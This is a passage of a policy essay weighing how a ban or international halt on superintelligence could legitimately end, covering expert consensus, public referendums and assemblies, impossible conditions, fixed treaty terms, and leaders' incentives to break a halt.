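The question should ask for probabilities, because someone who sees a 1% chance of disaster could still answer yes to "Do you think this method is safe?" A 1% chance of killing eight billion people means 80 million expected deaths. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, uses "virtually certain" to mean a probability of at least 99%. That is an unusually high standard for science, but it may be too low for superintelligence. Climate scientists can also check their models against more than a century of measurements,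 which nobody will have for superintelligence.

Even a well-run survey would measure only what experts believe, and the alchemists in Soares's example would have passed one. Governments could partly address this by also requiring a record of correct predictions about new generations of AI. This would combine Scher and colleagues' first two conditions, since the track record would show how reliable the consensus was.

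After a 30-year halt, most of today's researchers would also have retired, and few of their successors would have worked on frontier AI. If the halt went well, alignment research would have become a mature science by then. But the book's treaty funds that research only through voluntary contributions from member countries. Governments might enforce the ban strictly but neglect the research that could end it, in which case the next generation would know little more about alignment than this one does.

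### What would count as public buy-in

A poll, an election and a referendum measure different kinds of support. Polls are cheap, but the results of earlier ones on AI varied widely with the wording. People choose a party for many reasons, so an election victory for one that favours superintelligence would be weak evidence that voters wanted it. Voters in a referendum decide a single question, but companies expecting to earn trillions could spend heavily on the campaign.

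Ireland made its 2018 referendum on abortion better informed by first convening an assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens, who heard from experts and campaigners over several months and recommended a change. The public then approved the change with 66% of the vote. A similar assembly could hear from people who wanted to build a superintelligence and people who thought it would kill everyone. This would be slow, but a country that had already waited for scientific consensus could wait another year.

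Asking the whole world would be much harder. Suppose 80% of Americans and 30% of Indians were in favour. The average of the two national figures is 55%, but only about 39% of the people in the two countries would be in favour, because India has about 1.45 billion people and the United States about 340 million. Under MIRI's draft agreement, neither the average nor the combined share would matter, because the American and Chinese governments would decide, and China doesn't hold competitive national elections. Sanders says that people throughout the world must determine the future of AI, but his bill gives people outside the United States no vote.

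The public would also need to know what it was agreeing to. Many people might accept a superintelligence that an international body ran for everyone's benefit, but refuse the same system if one company owned it. A vote on a specific plan would therefore make more sense than a vote on superintelligence in general. The plan would cover who would control the system, who would receive the profits and how people could object later. It would also make sense to vote after scientists had reached their conclusion, because many people's answers depend on whether superintelligence is safe.

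Consent also raises a problem that safety doesn't, because people can change their minds. A country that regretted voting to close its nuclear power stations could build new ones, but one that regretted voting for superintelligence might not be able to undo it, even if the system worked as planned. This is a good reason to require more than a bare majority, or two votes several years apart.

### Conditions that nobody can meet

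A condition for ending a ban might be impossible to meet because no method of control exists, as Yampolskiy believes, or by definition, as it is for signatories who use "superintelligence" to mean something beyond human control. Careless drafting might also make it impossible. If nobody has the authority to declare a consensus, the ban would continue even after all scientists agreed. If the ban forbids the experiments that researchers need, they might never learn enough to agree.

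Each of these would have the same effect as a permanent ban for as long as it lasted. Lawmakers could fix the last two by naming a body to judge the evidence and allowing closely supervised experiments, but they could do nothing about the first. They would not have to know in advance whether Yampolskiy was right, and he would lose very little by accepting a ban that ended only with a proof. His best reason to refuse is that people might accept a bad proof and companies could lobby over the condition.

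The names of the bans are also a poor guide to how long they would last. Congress could repeal the "permanent" American ban with a majority in the House, usually 60 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature, without any evidence that superintelligence had become safe. Parliament could repeal the British one with a simple majority. One election could therefore be enough to overturn either ban. MIRI's halt is supposed to be temporary, but it might easily last longer because two rivals, the United States and China, would both have to agree to any fundamental change, according to MIRI's summary.

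None of the proposals uses a fixed term with the option to renew. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty began that way in 1970, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. A fixed term would reassure people who fear that a ban would continue out of habit. But each time the term ran out, the burden of proof would shift to the ban's supporters, because the ban would lapse unless they won the argument again. Scher and colleagues would prefer to start with a long halt and shorten it if the evidence allowed.

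### Ending a halt early

Scher and colleagues admit that their proposed agreement might not last as long as necessary. Leaders who suspected a secret project might consider abandoning the halt and building a superintelligence themselves.

A simple calculation shows when that would reduce the risk of extinction. Let p be the chance that the secret project succeeds if everyone else keeps to the halt, s the chance that its superintelligence would kill everyone, and q the chance that the leaders' own hurried superintelligence would. If they keep the halt, the risk is p × s. If they build one themselves, it is at least q. They should therefore consider building it only if

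q < p × s.

Suppose the secret project has a 30% chance of success and a 90% chance of killing everyone if it succeeds. Then p × s is 27%, so the leaders' own project would have to have less than a 27% chance of killing everyone, which is less than a third of the secret project's 90%. If the two projects were equally dangerous, ending the halt could never reduce the risk, because p can't be greater than 1. MIRI thinks nobody knows how to make a superintelligence much safer than anyone else's, so leaders who agreed would have no reason to join the race. They would do better to find and stop the secret project, and the agreement would allow them to use force as a last resort.

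But leaders care about more than extinction. If a rival built a superintelligence that obeyed it, the rival might dominate the world, and some governments would consider that almost as bad. This fear would grow as alignment research succeeded. At the start of a halt, nearly everyone would expect a superintelligence to destroy whoever built it, so governments would have little reason to cheat. After 20 years of progress, a government might believe that it had a 70% chance of keeping control. That would be far too low to end the halt, but it might tempt a government to cheat if it thought it was about to lose a war. The agreement could therefore be weakest just before researchers met the conditions for ending it.

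Scher and colleagues' globally monitored project would help with this. If countries were going to share the first superintelligence, none could expect to dominate the others by waiting for it, and each would have less to fear from rivals who waited. For this to work, governments would need to agree on the project long before the science was ready. They would also have to settle who would give the system its orders, which the United States and China might find harder to agree on than the halt itself.

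A country that wanted to build a superintelligence would gain little by leaving the agreement lawfully. The book's treaty would require a year's notice, during which the country would have to surrender or disable its large groups of AI chips and its equipment for making them. The other members could still attack it if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build a superintelligence. A government that wanted to race would probably ignore these rules. In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban intermediate-range nuclear missiles indefinitely, but the United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating.

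A false alarm could also end a halt. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons of mass destruction that inspectors never found. A secret AI project might be even harder to confirm, since a hidden data centre can look like an ordinary one from outside. Governments might also mistake a rival's permitted research for a secret project. Surprise inspections would reduce this danger, unless the suspected country vetoed them.
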